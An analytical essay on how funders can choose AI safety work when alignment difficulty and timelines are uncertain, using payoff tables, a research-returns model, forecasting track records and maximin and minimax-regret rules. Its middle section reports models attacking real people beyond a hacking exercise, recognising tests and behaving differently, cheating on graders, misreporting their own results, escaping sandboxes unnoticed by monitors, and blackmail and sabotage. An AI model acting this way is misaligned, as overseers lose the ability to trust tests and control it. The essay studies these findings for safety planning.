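Alignment difficulty is how much work it will take before advanced AI reliably does what its developers intend. Two funders can agree that advanced AI will probably arrive around 2032 and still want to fund completely different work because they disagree about this difficulty. Beliefs about it can change priorities more than beliefs about arrival dates do. A technical researcher who learns that advanced AI is coming in 2038 instead of 2030 might choose a slower project in the same field. If she learned that existing methods were already good enough, or that nobody could finish the work in time, she would have a reason to leave the field.

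### Three cases that call for different work

Suppose a funder has to choose one of three programmes, with these invented payoffs:

| Programme | Easy (30%) | Moderately hard (50%) | Close to unsolvable in time (20%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse and concentration of power | 8 | 4 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Technical alignment research | 2 | 10 | 1 | 5.8 |
| Slowing or stopping development | −2 | 6 | 9 | 4.2 |

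If alignment is easy, AI systems will do what their owners want, so the main danger is that some owners will use them to build a bioweapon or stage a coup. Slowing development would mostly delay the benefits. If alignment is moderately hard, extra research does the most to improve the chance of success. If it is close to unsolvable in the time available, research won't be enough, and the best remaining option is to gain time or not build the system.

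On these figures, she should fund technical research. Knowing the difficulty for certain would raise what she can expect to achieve from 5.8 to 9.2, a gain of 3.4, or more than half. If she keeps the probability of the easy case at 30%, she should switch to slowing development once she gives the hardest case more than a one-in-three chance.

The arrival date of advanced AI still matters because it helps determine how hard the safety problem is. A problem that takes 15 years of sequential work is moderately hard if advanced AI arrives in 2045 and close to unsolvable if it arrives in 2030.

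Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) was an early argument for spreading effort across easier and harder versions of the safety problem. The company thought a wide range of difficulty was plausible and chose not to plan for only one level.

| Case | What would be true | What Anthropic planned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing training methods are largely sufficient, and the main risks are misuse, automation and shifts in international power | Speed up beneficial uses, and perhaps help policymakers with the remaining risks |
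| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it | Identify the dangers, and find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people | Gather evidence that safety methods fail, and sound the alarm so that institutions prevent such systems |

Anthropic aimed most of its research at the intermediate case, where it expected research to make the most difference. It also wanted better ways to measure how safe a system is, which would be useful in all three cases. Good measurements could show that a system is safe, reveal which risks remain, or convince other people that development has to stop.

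In 2023 Anthropic mentioned halting AI progress only under the pessimistic case. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants to slow down even though he thinks the safety problem is solvable. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them. Today's models can do both, and Amodei thinks studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind because of AI's growing role in building its successors and the July attack in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

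Anthropic has begun to move people as well as money toward safety work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is transferring more than 100 others.

Anthropic's burden of proof also seems to have shifted. In 2023 it wrote that people should act as if they might be in a pessimistic case until they had enough evidence that they weren't. In November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that he believes safe AI is possible and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". A lack of evidence was a reason for caution under the 2023 rule, but under the later one the company continues until it is persuaded that safe AI isn't possible.

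The argument in Lifland's reply for the AI Futures Project, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), depends on how hard the safety problem is. He doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI doing much of the research. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. He therefore wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei and Lifland both expect very fast progress, so better forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive would do little to reconcile their plans.

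### What more research is worth when nobody knows how much is needed

A funder deciding whether to pay for more technical research would like to know how much the problem needs, but estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. Cotton-Barratt worked out what the funder can still conclude, using a model in which a problem has a difficulty D, measured here in researcher-years. The model assumes that D researcher-years solve the problem completely and that less work than that achieves nothing. It is meant for problems so poorly understood that nobody would put more than about 30% on D lying between any given figure and ten times that figure.

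With so little to go on, a reasonable approximation is that D is equally likely to fall in any doubling between a lowest plausible value a and a highest plausible value b. In other words, the logarithm of D is spread evenly between ln a and ln b. The chance that x researcher-years are enough is the share of that range below ln x:

P(D ≤ x) = (ln x − ln a) ÷ (ln b − ln a) = ln(x/a) ÷ ln(b/a)

Doubling x adds ln 2 to the top of the fraction wherever x started, so every doubling inside the range adds the same chance:

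Gain from one doubling = ln 2 ÷ ln(b/a)

If a is 100 researcher-years and b is 100,000, the gain is 0.693 ÷ 6.908, or about 10 percentage points.

| Total work, in researcher-years | Chance that it is enough | Gain from ten more researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 1.4 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 33% | 0.14 |
| 2,000 | 43% | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 67% | 0.014 |
| 50,000 | 90% | 0.003 |

Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years raises the chance of solving the problem by the same 10 points as going from 10,000 to 20,000, but takes a tenth as many additional researcher-years. Someone who was sure the problem needed 1,500 would expect the first increase to solve it and would see no point in the second. If she doesn't know how hard the problem is, she is too confident about both.

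The field's failure so far is also evidence about how hard the problem is. If the field has done 1,000 researcher-years without success, she can rule out every difficulty below that, and the chance that the next doubling works rises from 10% to 15%. But failure also makes it more likely that no solution exists. If she began with a 20% chance that the problem was unsolvable, that chance rises to 27%, and the next doubling has only an 11% chance of working.

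Changing the upper limit affects the result surprisingly little. If b is a million researcher-years instead of 100,000, a doubling adds 7.5 points instead of 10. Cotton-Barratt applied the same idea to nuclear fusion. Assuming an even chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times today's, he estimated that research returned $22 for every dollar. If an even chance required 10,000 times today's total, the return would still be about $11. He concluded that difficulty should usually affect a priority less than the size of the benefit or the amount others are already spending.

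He made two exceptions. Work on a problem is worth very little if the problem is probably impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, or can't possibly be solved soon, like sending people to other stars. Learning whether alignment needs 5,000 researcher-years or 20,000 would therefore help a funder little, since technical research is worth funding either way. It would help her much more to know whether existing methods already suffice or whether no amount of work would be enough in time.

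The model can also be used to roughly estimate the value of a slowdown. If the total stock of safety work grows by 25% a year, a two-year delay makes it 1.56 times as large and adds about 6 percentage points to the chance of success in the example. A ten-year delay makes it 9.3 times as large and adds 32 points. On these numbers, Lifland's many years look necessary, since Amodei's year or two seems to bring only a modest benefit. But if AI agents multiplied the stock of safety work tenfold during a two-year delay, and their work was as good as people's, that delay would add 33 points.

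The assumption that each doubling of work adds equally to the chance of success fails in several ways that matter for AI. One is that any solution may require a fixed amount of work. Suppose it needs 5,000 researcher-years of testing on top of the unknown part. The first 5,000 researcher-years then add nothing to the chance of success, while going from 5,000 to 10,000 adds 57 percentage points. A funder who stopped early because she saw no return would miss that gain.

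Early work does less than the simple formula suggests if the safety problem has several parts that all have to be solved. If there are three independent parts, each with the range of difficulty in the table, then 1,000 researcher-years on each gives about a 4% chance of solving all three, and doubling the work raises that to 8%. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 researcher-years on each raises the chance from 30% to 45%. Finishing two parts might achieve nothing if the third contains almost all the difficulty.

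Worse, a partial solution can look complete. The model depends on people recognising success, but a training method might remove every fault that testers can find and leave the ones they can't. Suppose the next doubling adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a real solution and 5 to the chance of a false one that persuades a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back. If a false solution does twice as much harm as a real one does good, the extra research achieves nothing on balance.

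### What could reveal the difficulty in time

Watching whether safety methods keep working as models improve would give the most direct evidence of how hard the safety problem is. But Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic cases might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist.

A reassuring safety assessment can go out of date quickly, as happened with Claude Mythos 5 in 2026. In June, Anthropic (2026) rated the model's alignment risk "very low". In Anthropic's tests it behaved about as well as the company's Opus 4.8 model and better than other developers' models, but it often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, sometimes without saying so. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave it a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment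 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

The institute's researchers then recreated the exercise in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

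Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. The safety problem may be getting easier if the cause was training, but the tests may be losing their value if it was awareness.

In December 2026, UK AISI wrote that alignment is not solved. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. In 96% of runs, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

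Two forum posts from November add evidence from Anthropic's models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) took figures from the company's own audits, which examine activity inside the model for signs that awareness of a test affected its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat, then added a line to the instructions saying that the task measured behaviour.

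| Measurement | Earlier models | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Audit transcripts in which test awareness shaped a choice | 32% to 36% | 43% (Mythos 5.2) |
| Cheating without the added line | 57% (Fable 5.1) | 34% (Fable 5.2) |
| Cheating with the added line | 53% (Fable 5.1) | 7% (Fable 5.2) |
| Escapes from the weakest simulated sandbox with no alarm, as a share of attempts | Under 15% | 45% (Mythos 5.2) |
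| Hardest maths solved without written working, by the time a strong student would need | 6 minutes | 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |

The last two rows measure ability rather than inclination, because AISI asked the models to try to escape. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor saw only the models' actions, not their written reasoning. These results still matter for judging how hard the safety problem is, because overseers have less to check when a model can do more without writing anything down.

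The cheating result is the clearest sign that a label can change behaviour. A tester who saw only the labelled runs would underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating about fivefold. The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, though, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Good behaviour is weak evidence of alignment when a model suspects it is being tested. Suppose someone thinks a model is as likely to be misaligned as aligned. An aligned model would pass a given test 95% of the time. A misaligned one would pass 30% of the time if it didn't suspect a test, and 90% if it did.

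| Does the model suspect a test? | Chance that it is aligned after a pass | Chance that it is aligned after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No | 76% | 7% |
| Yes | 51% | 33% |

If a model suspects it is being tested, a pass barely changes the estimate, because a misaligned model would probably have passed too, though a failure is still informative. Repeating the test a hundred times doesn't help much if the model recognises it every time. This is partly why the 96% figure matters, although a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. As cheema points out, Anthropic's latest system card gives little or no estimate of how much test awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

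Models sometimes behave worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that reason a lot about how they will be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test may explain part of the difference. The scores were still useful for comparing models, because those that scored better tended to behave better in use, but they were less reliable as estimates of how often a model would misbehave.

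Besides running fixed tests, OpenAI monitors models doing real work and gives AI auditors large amounts of computing power to search for misbehaviour. Real work contains fewer clues that suggest a test, but rare failures may take a long time to appear, and monitors may miss them. Auditors can look for rare failures before one does damage, but models may detect that they are in a simulated environment.

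Even perfect tests of today's models would leave open the hardest part of the question, which is whether safety methods will work on systems whose output researchers don't understand. Researchers can still read most of what today's models produce and judge whether it is right, so they can't yet test this. According to Inc. Russia (2026), the heads of AISI told the British prime minister on 30 November that they had no reliable evidence that existing safeguards could control more powerful systems. A company can decide in advance which test results would make it stop, but it may learn that it is in the pessimistic case only after building a system it should not have built.

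### The optimists' and the pessimists' reading

*Alignment is not solved* (Leike, January 2026) gives the optimists' case. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, had worried that heavy use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, would produce agents that pursued their own goals and hid them. Early models trained this way did lie, cheat on tests and resort to blackmail in experiments, but fairly simple changes to the training data then made a large difference. In Anthropic's automated audits, each of its main models in the second half of 2025 was better aligned than the one before, and one kind of harmful behaviour by agents fell to essentially zero.

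Leike considered whether the improvement came from models getting better at spotting tests. Anthropic found and removed training data that had made its Opus 4.5 model much more aware of being tested, and the model became less aware and better behaved. Leike's best guess was that this awareness explained only a minor part of the improvement.

On this view, AI systems whose research people can still check would align superintelligence. Today's models are only a few improvements away from that role, so developers can adapt their safeguards step by step. Even so, Leike said that aligning systems whose actions people can't follow was an unsolved problem, and reported little progress, despite months of work, on hard tasks without clear criteria for success.

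Some later evidence favours the optimists. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan of how often models exploit flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The wide range between companies suggests that cheating depends heavily on how developers train their models, though some models could also cheat less because they recognise the test. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Greenblatt's view that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He thinks political will and serious investment could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

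Since Leike wrote, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) has described four more kinds of failure, in which leading models working as agents sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. These failures show that removing one kind of misbehaviour didn't prevent others, though they don't show that the earlier fixes stopped working.

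Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, made the pessimists' case in three public lectures in November. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) argue in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that training produces models that pursue high scores, and that penalising cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Christiano considers the Hugging Face attack close to a rehearsal for a takeover; the main things missing were the ambition to take full control and a view of humans as obstacles. He calls the available fixes "promising but partial" and thinks building AI as quickly and easily as possible would carry roughly an even chance of takeover.

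A pessimist can see a steady score on alignment tests as bad news. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor on most of these tests but showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi expects tests to become more misleading and the problem to get harder as models improve, and so treats a similar score as a sign that alignment is falling behind. An optimist could answer that a more capable model had behaved no worse.

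Even a simple training mistake can support either optimism or pessimism about the safety problem. HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem*, relaying an Axios investigation, reports that Anthropic threw away three days of training on a model in February after finding unwanted behaviour. A later review found problems, including chances to cheat, in more than 10% of the model's active training environments. Optimists can point out that engineers know how to repair faulty environments, while pessimists can reply that one of the most safety-minded companies was rewarding its model for cheating without noticing. Some of the researchers Axios interviewed think the technical problems are solvable, and others want their employers to permanently stop training smarter models.

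The evidence is strongest against the view that the problem is easy. A leading developer rated a model's alignment risk very low a month before that model attacked strangers, so the methods and tests of mid-2026 were not good enough. The evidence does much less to show whether the problem is moderately hard or close to unsolvable. Optimists and pessimists mostly agree that developers can correct the faults they find, but disagree about whether a corrected model has become more honest or better at hiding its faults.

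An early look at Fable 5.2 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has fewer faults or just less visible ones. It cheated in only about 10% of peralice's benchmark runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model. Some of the runs marked as cheating looked at first like grader errors, but closer inspection showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. If researchers keep finding fewer faults even when they look this closely, the optimists' view becomes more credible, but a falling count isn't reassuring if the remaining faults keep getting harder to find.

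## Choosing when probabilities or the direction of an effect are unknown

An expected-value calculation needs a probability for each case. In many of the cases that matter most in AI safety, such as a model that seems corrected but is hiding its faults, someone has to judge the probability. People who can't defend their judgements, or can't agree on whether an action helps or harms, may need another way to choose. How much they need one depends on how unreliable the probabilities are.

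### How far to trust a probability of catastrophe

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can justify its estimate of a driver's risk by pointing to accidents among similar drivers, but nothing in the past is much like extinction caused by AI. Physicists can estimate the chance of a giant asteroid impact from thousands of small ones, because they understand how size and frequency are related. Nobody has such a model of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and people's judgements differ enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other:

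| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

They also argue that a good track record can't show whom to believe, because scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answered different questions, with true probabilities anywhere from 0 to 100%, they would need about a hundred million questions for the first to have a 95% chance of being ahead on the standard logarithmic score.

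That number is so large partly because the forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, and if every question concerned an event with a chance below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. Researchers could therefore test whether forecasters exaggerate rare risks in general, but not whether skill at judging other rare events carries over to extinction.

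Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the published estimates of extinction risk are too high. People who already worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible when it then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the high end of her range.

Their objection is partly about legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may build owes those people reasons they could accept, and a forecaster's hunch isn't such a reason. They don't object to companies and other private decision-makers using forecasts, so the argument applies much more to a legislator than to a donor choosing between grants.

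*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and they recommend policies that suit a range of estimates without saying what the range is. As an example of useful numbers for an event with no obvious precedent, the reply cites Metaculus forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Forecasters put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still ruling it out.

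The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* compares the sceptics to people who dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 because predicting a pandemic still required unproven assumptions. It accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of treating deep uncertainty about a danger as certainty of safety. It also points out that skilled forecasters' estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war have differed tenfold, though Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider that danger speculative.

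The claim that every choice implies some probability is nearly right, but it fails when the choice doesn't depend on weighing costs and benefits. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 10,000 units, and a licensing rule would remove a tenth of the risk for 3 units. The rule breaks even at a risk of 3 ÷ (0.1 × 10,000), or 0.3%. An official who rejects it because the danger doesn't justify the cost is acting as if the risk were below 0.3%, even if she never names a figure. But if she rejects it because she thinks the state has no right to impose it, her choice implies nothing about the risk, so the claim doesn't rebut the legitimacy argument.

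Whether unreliable estimates matter depends on the break-even point. At 0.3%, the median superforecaster in the tournament would support the rule and at least a quarter of the AI experts would oppose it, so the official's decision depends on whose estimate she uses. If the rule cost 200 units, it would break even at 20%, and at least three-quarters of each group would reject it. If the rule's other benefits covered its cost, she wouldn't need a probability at all.

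In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should concentrate on measures of that last kind. Their alternative is resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. Their examples include technical expertise in government, early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and a healthy free press. They expect these to help whatever AI turns out to be. They are more cautious about open model releases and competition between regulators, which would add resilience if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

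*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay from AI as Normal Technology, adds that dangerous capabilities can be kept out of the wrong hands for a few months at most, because rivals catch up so quickly. To extend that delay, a government would have to restrict open models and even paid access to capable ones.

The AI Futures Project supports many of the same measures, including transparency rules, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and describes Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps 75% allies. Adopting these measures doesn't require settling the argument about probabilities, but that argument does matter for restrictions on development. On such restrictions, a reader of the 2024 essay made the good objection that if a policy ought to help even when the risk is negligible, it ought to help when the risk is high as well. A package of only cheap, uncontroversial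 measures could help if the risk is negligible but fail to help if it is high.

Better methods could also make the estimates easier to defend. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, want developers to set out each path from a hazard to a harm, estimate the likelihood of every step and account for links between steps. In one version, independent experts would audit the work and regulators would compare the result with a limit set in advance. All five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine such estimates with fixed requirements that apply however unlikely an accident is. Using this approach for AI would give a legislator reasons to show the public, though many of the estimates would still rest on judgement.

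### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about forecasting milestones, such as benchmark scores or economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them. In October 2026 Todd published a track record covering 18 months, in which nearly everyone had underestimated progress.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
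| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and hundreds of other important open problems by October |

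Todd's forecasts for the first two were more bullish than most. The general public, like the superforecasters, did worse than AI experts. Company leaders were the main exception to the pattern, since they were usually a little too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

The scenario *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than has occurred on most measures, but it underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd says events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, put the figure at about 65% for measurable progress in February and raised it to about 75% in July (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). Most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on GDP or employment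 by now.

Many of the misses probably share a cause, so it would be easy to read too much into this record. Todd explains that AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Many of his forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one. Dozens of forecasts that were too low for the same reason are closer to one mistake than to dozens, and averaging more forecasters wouldn't have corrected it.

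The record does weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who insists on using extinction estimates should prefer those of superforecasters to those of AI experts. The superforecasters' predictions of AI progress were less accurate than the experts'. This removes a reason for setting aside the experts' extinction estimates, though it doesn't show that the experts are better judges of extinction.

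A planner should give more weight to early arrival than an uncorrected 2025 forecast would. She shouldn't move her dates earlier each time someone cites the record, because many forecasters have already adjusted for it. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his mistakes at the end of 2025.

AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, as Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). This makes forecasts of milestones much easier to get. Researchers still have to find out how well the systems handle the conditional questions that officials need answered, such as how much a new law would change the chance of a catastrophe.

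### Choosing without probabilities

Deep uncertainty means that people can't agree on, or can't defend, the probabilities or the model. For these situations, decision theorists have proposed several rules that compare payoffs without weighting them by likelihood.

The funder with two programmes, S for early arrival and L for late arrival, could add a third, H, as a hedge. H might train people who can test today's models and could later switch to other work.

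| Programme | AI comes early | AI comes late | Expected payoff at a 30% chance of early arrival | Worst payoff | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 10 | 4 | 5.8 | 4 | 4 |
| L | 1 | 8 | **5.9** | 1 | 9 |
| H | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.8 | **5.5** | **3.5** |

The maximin rule picks the option whose worst payoff is highest:

Maximin: maxₐ minₛ u(a, s)

Regret is the gap between what an option yields in a given case and what the best option for that case would have yielded. The minimax-regret rule picks the option whose greatest regret is smallest, or as *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) puts it, the one that is never very far from the best available choice:

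Regret: r(a, s) = max_b u(b, s) − u(a, s)

Minimax regret: minₐ maxₛ r(a, s)

If the funder chooses H and AI comes early, she gets 6.5 when S would have given her 10, a regret of 3.5. If it comes late, she gets 5.5 when L would have given her 8, a regret of 2.5. H is the best choice under both rules, but L has the highest expected payoff if she accepts the 30% estimate.

However, H doesn't have the highest expected payoff at any probability. L beats it whenever the chance of early arrival is below about 31%, and S beats it whenever the chance is above 30%. If the payoffs scale with the money, she can do better than H by giving 62% of the grant to S and 38% to L. That yields 6.58 if AI comes early and 5.52 if it comes late, slightly more than H in both cases. Before funding a programme designed as a hedge, she should check whether splitting the money between other programmes would hedge better.

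The rules also lead to different splits. To minimise her greatest regret, she should give S a share equal to L's greatest regret divided by the sum of both options' greatest regrets, or 9 ÷ (9 + 4), about 69%. Her regret is then 2.8 in either case. The economist Charles Manski worked out this formula in 2009 for a planner choosing between two medical treatments, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that it is meant to balance two possible errors. Under maximin, she would give S about 54%, which guarantees a payoff of 5.85 whenever AI arrives. A funder who maximises expected payoff at 30% would still give everything to L. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that when neither of two options is always better, minimax regret always leads to a split, maximin sometimes does, and maximising expected payoff almost never does.

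The statistician Abraham Wald proposed maximin in 1950 as a reasonable choice for people with no probabilities to start from. A year later Leonard Savage called it "ultrapessimistic", according to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019). The rule compares options only by their worst payoffs. If S yielded 1,000 instead of 10 when AI came early, maximin would still choose H. A study that makes the worst case much less likely also doesn't change the choice unless it rules that case out. In AI safety, maximin often can't rank the options at all. For example, if the funder adds a case in which alignment is impossible and every programme yields nothing, all three have a worst payoff of zero.

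Minimax regret handles the hopeless case, because regret there is zero whatever the funder does. But its answer can depend on options she would never pick. Suppose a company proposes a crash programme that yields 14 if AI comes early and nothing if it comes late. The best possible early payoff is now 14, so H's greatest regret rises to 7.5 while S's stays at 4. Under minimax regret, she should now switch from H to S, even though she won't fund the crash programme, whose own greatest regret is 8. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) warns that firms competing for money could exploit this by submitting proposals just to change the ranking, and suggests measuring regret against the median option instead of the best.

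*Econometrics For Decision Making* defends the rule. When a single option minimises the greatest regret, no other option is at least as good in every case and better in some, so the chooser hasn't made an obvious mistake. But no other option beat S in this way either before or after the crash programme appeared.

Both rules usually depend on a few extreme scenarios, so someone has to decide which scenarios are credible enough to include. Even a one-in-a-million scenario can determine the choice if it is included. The funder has avoided stating a probability for early arrival, but she still needs a rough sense of which scenarios are too unlikely to include.

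Robust decision-making is a method for handling thousands of scenarios. Lempert and Popper trace it to work at the RAND Corporation in the early 1990s on problems such as climate change and eastern Europe's move from communism to markets. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) sets out the method. Analysts use a computer to test a candidate strategy in many plausible futures and find the conditions in which it does badly. They then change the strategy to deal with those conditions and test it again. They want a strategy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in nearly every future, even if it is the best in none. Lempert (2015) adds that such strategies should usually change as new information arrives.

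The funder could apply a simple version by deciding that any payoff of at least 5 is good enough. S fails if AI comes late, L fails if it comes early, and H passes in both cases. She would then look for conditions that could make H fail, such as its staff being too specialised to switch. The method is good at exposing weak points that an average would hide, but its result depends on the threshold she chooses. At 6, nothing would pass, and at 4, S would pass too.

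These rules are most useful as a check on an expected-value calculation. At a 30% chance of early arrival, choosing H instead of L lowers the funder's expected payoff by only 0.1 and avoids a regret of 9 if the 30% is badly wrong, so H is a good choice for anyone who doesn't trust the figure. At 10%, H lowers her expected payoff by 1.7 compared with L, and at 80% it lowers it by 2.5 compared with S. In those cases, she would need serious doubts about her forecast to prefer H.

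### Spreading the work across a community

A community has a reason to spread its work that has nothing to do with caution, because the best opportunities in any one scenario run out. The rule for dividing effort between early and late arrival extends to any number of scenarios. Let pᵢ be the probability of scenario i, kᵢ the leverage of work aimed at it and xᵢ the amount of work it gets. With logarithmic returns, one more unit of work on scenario i adds pᵢkᵢ ÷ xᵢ, and the best share for each scenario is its leverage-weighted probability:

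xᵢ ÷ Σⱼ xⱼ = pᵢkᵢ ÷ Σⱼ pⱼkⱼ

Here is an invented example for a field of 1,000 people:

| AI arrives | Probability | Leverage | Best number of people | Actual number | Value of one more person, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 25% | 3 | 448 | 600 | 0.75 |
| 2030 to 2037 | 35% | 1.5 | 313 | 250 | 1.25 |
| After 2037 | 40% | 1 | 239 | 150 | 1.59 |

The actual division does only as much damage as losing 5% of the people and dividing the rest perfectly, even though it looks badly wrong. Neglecting a scenario almost entirely is much worse. If 850 people prepared for arrival before 2030, 140 for the middle period and 10 for the last, the field would do about as well as a field half its size with the best division. Rough estimates of probability and leverage are therefore good enough for funders, as long as they don't almost entirely neglect any credible scenario.

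Delaney's advice to specialise still applies to individuals, who need not each divide their week into three. One researcher hardly changes the totals and usually achieves more by becoming very good at one thing. In his essay for Forethought, Ord leaves the shape of the whole portfolio to funders, career advisers and movement builders.

A small funder shouldn't copy the ideal shares either. If everyone else's money is already in place, she should put all of hers where one more person is worth most, which in the example is arrival after 2037. After about 40 more people have joined that group, adding someone to the middle period is worth just as much, and she should start dividing new money between the two. A foundation that supplies half the field's funding would pass that point with its first few grants, so it has to consider the whole distribution.

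The objection also holds only if she can see the gap. Nobody has a good count of how the field divides its effort, and twenty small funders who read the same essay about neglected late scenarios could fill the gap several times over. She should ask other funders what they plan to support before she moves all her funding. If she can't find out, she should probably rely on what she knows about particular people and projects rather than guess at the totals.

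### When nobody knows which direction is good

Hedges and portfolios help when people know what each kind of work achieves but not which scenario will happen. They help much less when people don't know whether the work does good or harm.

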